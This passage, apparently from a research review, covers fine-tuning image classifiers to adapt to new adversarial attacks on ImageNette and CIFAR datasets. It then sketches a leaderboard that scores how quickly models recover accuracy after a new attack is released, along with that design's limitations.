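The researchers also tested the penalty during fine-tuning alone, using 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The penalty usually raised union accuracy, for example by 8.7 points for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope. A version that needs less computation, because it uses random noise instead of attacks, helped in initial training but often did harm in fine-tuning. The method seems to beat training from scratch only on CIFAR-10, as it did worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Results also depended on which attack came first, and how to choose it is an open question.

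A leaderboard could score adaptation by releasing a new attack and averaging each model's accuracy over the following day. With the penalty, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under StAdv is 48.2% for the first 3.5 hours and 65.1% after the update, an average of about 63%. Without it, accuracy is 2.1% for the first 2.4 hours and 54.3% after the update, an average of about 49%. This score rewards both generality before the update and learning from the new attack. A fuller version would also test older attacks, so that forgetting how to resist them lowers the score.

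Such a test would measure response time from when the defender receives the attack. Real attackers may use a method for weeks before anyone notices, and a quick update offers no protection during that period, so robustness to unforeseen attacks would still matter.

The maintainers would also need attacks that are new to everyone. If they released StAdv or ReColor today, competitors could enter models that had already trained on them. Talluri similarly criticises the continual-training experiments for using a closed set of known attacks, which offers no guarantee against other kinds. Finally, each entry would be a training procedure instead of a finished model. To compare speeds fairly, the maintainers would have to run every team's updates on the same hardware, adding training to the already large amount of computation this kind of leaderboard requires.
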